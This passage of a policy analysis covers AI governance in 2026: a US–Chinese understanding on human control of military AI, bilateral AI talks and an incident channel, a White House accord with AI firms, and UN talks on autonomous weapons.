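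The unwritten understanding on human involvement in military AI, reached at the same meeting, is broader. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said it covered any "major military operation" and would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. It is unclear, for example, whether a commander who approves a list of targets in a few seconds would satisfy the understanding.

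The two governments that declined to affirm human responsibility for AI weapons in February were reportedly affirming something similar nine months later. They had either changed their views or objected to the A Coruña text or the countries backing it, rather than to the principle. Either way, their refusal did little to predict what they would do next.

### The US-Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials held one round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks resumed in September 2026, when Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a round in the United States, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Days later, Trump and Xi made the dialogue official at their summit in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

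ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue for exchanging "views on risks and benefits", so neither side promised to limit anything. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese foreign ministry's text uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry said it respected the American wording.

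In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could help each country judge the other's safeguards.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, the US and China would each first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The order that Trump revoked would not have met the first requirement, because it covered training runs and test results rather than accidents. But it had given the Commerce Department a process for collecting sensitive information from developers, which the US would now have to rebuild.

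United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the next exchange for November 27. No account of its results seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place or produced anything.

The talks are modest evidence against a race. China agreed to them even though the United States had revoked its reporting order 20 months earlier and had twice refused to sign international texts. China also kept its older position. At a briefing on 28 September, a reporter suggested that the dialogue reflected American ideas more than Chinese ones and asked whether China was changing its approach. The foreign ministry's spokesman answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, Sputnik reported.

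The United States and China kept competing while they talked. The chip restrictions of 16 November came three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the Treasury, Bessent's department, helped direct them, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If China now builds its own chips faster, those restrictions are a more likely cause than any declaration the United States declined to sign.

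Trump's statements were also hard to interpret. On 19 November he said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, The Korea Times reported. During the same trip he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. A Chinese planner would probably learn more from the chip rule than from either remark.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

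The accord partly reversed the direction set in January 2025, since the president who had ended compulsory reporting now wanted outsiders to check AI companies. It did not restore the duty to report training runs to the government, and internal controls and audits don't limit what a company may train. The six companies signed together, so none was responding to a rival's earlier signature. That summer's accidents and the growing pressure for legislation had given them all a reason to sign.

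### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The countries that met in Geneva in November 2026 had made more progress than their weak final agreement suggests. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that before the conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. Khaama Press reported that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon.

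The United States, Russia and Israel blocked that proposal. Russia's procedural objections also led to some formal sessions being cancelled, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). The experts who draft the rules will also recommend whether they should be binding. One diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

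The three opponents had no commitment to drop, because no treaty on these weapons existed. Their opposition is still a partial test of whether refusal spreads, and so far it hasn't spread far. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews, about as many as had supported similar resolutions in the two previous years. But voting for a resolution requires little of a government, and some of those countries may be developing autonomous weapons while they wait for a treaty.

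If the talks fail, the supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, where no single country could block it. Governments did this with the landmine ban in 1997, but without the United States or Russia.
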